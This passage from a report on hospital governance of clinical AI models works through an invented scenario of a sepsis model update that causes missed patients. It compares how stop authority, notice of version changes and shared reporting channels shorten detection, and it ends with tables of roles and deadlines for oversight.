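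*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends the same order for laboratories, with thresholds for stopping the system set in advance and, where warranted, a new validation before anyone reactivates it. In a trial on sepsis data, *AEGIS*, a scheme for governing medical AI that changes over time, rejected any version of the model that caught less than 65% of cases and required clinical review below 66%. Those limits served to demonstrate the scheme, and a hospital should not copy them. A one-point gap would also mean little in a sample of 60 patients, where a single miss changes the result by 1.7 percentage points.

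The hospitals' last condition is that they run a fixed set of test notes every morning from now on. If a note that used to produce an alarm no longer does, the restriction returns the same day.

### The same fault with one piece missing

**Nobody at the three hospitals may restrict the software between meetings.** The nurse reports the low score and the deputy sees the new version number, but they must wait for the committee, which holds a special meeting on Thursday of the following week, nine days after the change. By then, 18 extra patients have been missed instead of four. If everyone waited for the ordinary quarterly meeting, six or seven weeks away on average, the number would be about 90.

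*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which is meant for small and medium-sized firms, combines automatic alerts with monthly or quarterly meetings at which experts decide whether to intervene. That schedule suits a slow decline in accuracy, but it would leave this fault running for weeks after the alert. The hospitals would also be in a worse legal position for continuing to use the system after Wednesday's warning. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a hospital that fails to withdraw a poorly performing system could breach its duty to provide safe equipment.

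A committee with the authority to switch off a system may still be slow to do so. Michigan's committee switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020, between three and four weeks after the university's first Covid-19 admission. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The total number of alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. That rise was gradual, reaching 11% after one week and 15% after two, so Michigan was probably one or two weeks late rather than four.

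**No right to notice of changes.** Without a version number in the log, the deputy sees one low score at a hospital where the software misses about two patients a month anyway. The chance of a fault is about 2%, so she reasonably files the report as an expected miss. Unless further reports change her mind, the hospitals find the fault by counting misses, after an average of 11 days and 23 extra missed patients. The investigation then starts without anyone knowing that the model has changed, and each week this adds costs €28,000 in extra nurses.

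A notice clause helps only if the larger AI firm labels its versions, so the hospitals should have the test notes as well. They could also avoid renting the model. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a sepsis predictor that the University of California San Diego built on Mixtral, an open model, and ran in its own cloud. The stated benefit was that patient data stayed inside the hospital's firewall, but a model on the hospital's own servers should also stay the same until the hospital changes it. The hospital then has to maintain the model, which Hospital C could hardly do alone.

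**Without a shared channel**, Hospital C still restricts its software on Wednesday afternoon, but Hospitals A and B hear nothing about the missed patient. The software company tells them that the model has changed, but they could easily leave a routine update notice until the next week. Reports from their own nurses don't stand out either. Hospital A expects about ten misses a week, so it groups the reports and does not open the log for each one.

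The hospitals also no longer have a joint count. Hospital A needs more than four days to collect 30 cases, and Hospital B needs 11 days. Allowing again for late outcomes, chart reading and counts that fall short of 12, Hospital A finds the fault after about 13 or 14 days on average and Hospital B after about 25 days. Together they miss 33 extra patients, and Hospital C prevented almost none of these misses even though it did everything right.

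Similar faults can occur in several places at once. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that alert malfunctions tend to follow the same patterns across health care organisations. In *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports*, one report describes a system that gave staff no alarm when patients outnumbered beds. Several other customers and vendors reproduced the error, and it went to the top of the list locally and at the vendors.

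| Arrangements (all figures invented) | Hospitals restrict the software | Extra missed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in place | Within two days | 4 |
| No stop authority | After 9 days | 18 |
| No right to notice of changes | After about 11 days | 23 |
| No shared channel | C on the second day, A after about 13, B after about 25 | 33 |

Other assumptions would change the order. If Hospital A's nurse had made the first report, the missing channel would have mattered far less, because Hospital A has most of the patients.

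### Tables to adapt

The deadlines below are suggestions, except the one for the producer's legal report. An organisation should replace the suggested deadlines with times its own staff can meet at night and at weekends.

| Body | What it may do | What it reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior nurse or doctor on duty | Restrict or stop the system on the ward | The fault, to the safety reviewer and the system owner | Immediately |
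| Safety reviewer | Grade the report and page the owner | Serious cases, to the committee's chair | 30 minutes |
| System owner or deputy | Restrict or stop the system everywhere in the organisation, and start the fallback | The fault and the version, to the producer and other operators | One hour after the page |
| Other operators | Restrict or stop their own systems | Whether the fault affects them, to the shared channel | One day |
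| Oversight committee | Confirm or lift a stop, set restart conditions and allow a restart | Its decision and reasons, to the owner and the board | Chair by the next working day, full committee within a week |
| Producer | Restore an earlier version, correct the system or withdraw it | What changed, to all operators; serious incidents, to the authority | One day for operators; the legal limit for the authority |
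| Upstream model supplier | Keep the old model available | Planned changes, to the producer | 30 days before the change |
| Senior clinician | Arrange examinations and treatment | What happened and what is still unknown, to patients and families | As soon as staff identify them |
| Funder | Release money for the fallback | The warning, to other operators it funds | One working day |

A small organisation cannot fill all these posts, and according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), even the Joint Commission's shorter list will plausibly require substantial new investment from hospitals. For this reason, Ngwu ties the requirements to roles rather than to a particular committee, but insists that every setting have explicit ownership, documented evidence, a tested response and the authority to restrict or stop the system. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that basic safeguards, simple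 sampling and manual review may be enough for smaller organisations to monitor language models.

Hospital C alone would need 100 days to record 30 patients who deteriorate, so it should rely on test notes and a partner hospital rather than on statistics.

| Task | Lighter version for a small organisation |
|---|---|
| Ownership | One named owner, and a deputy who is never on leave at the same time |
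| Stopping | Anyone in charge of a shift may stop the system, and a one-page instruction beside the screen explains how |
| Fallback | A written routine that staff try out twice a year |
| Monitoring | Ten fixed test notes each morning, and a monthly reading of the chart of every patient who deteriorated |
| Reporting | One telephone number at the producer and one at a partner hospital that uses the same system |
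| Restart | The owner and a clinician from the partner hospital agree in writing that the failed cases now pass |

The charts matter because staff report few failures. For this reason, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that incident reports are probably not enough, and that radiologists should also read a random selection of the images the AI has classified as normal. The clinic's equivalent would be to examine a few low-scoring patients each week.

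Either version needs a rehearsal. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026) describes a two-day online exercise held in July 2026, the first national one designed for American health care. It examined how information flows through the sector during a widespread disruption. Hospital C could hold its rehearsal in an afternoon. Someone would hand the deputy an invented report of a low score, and a colleague at Hospital A would note when the telephone rang.
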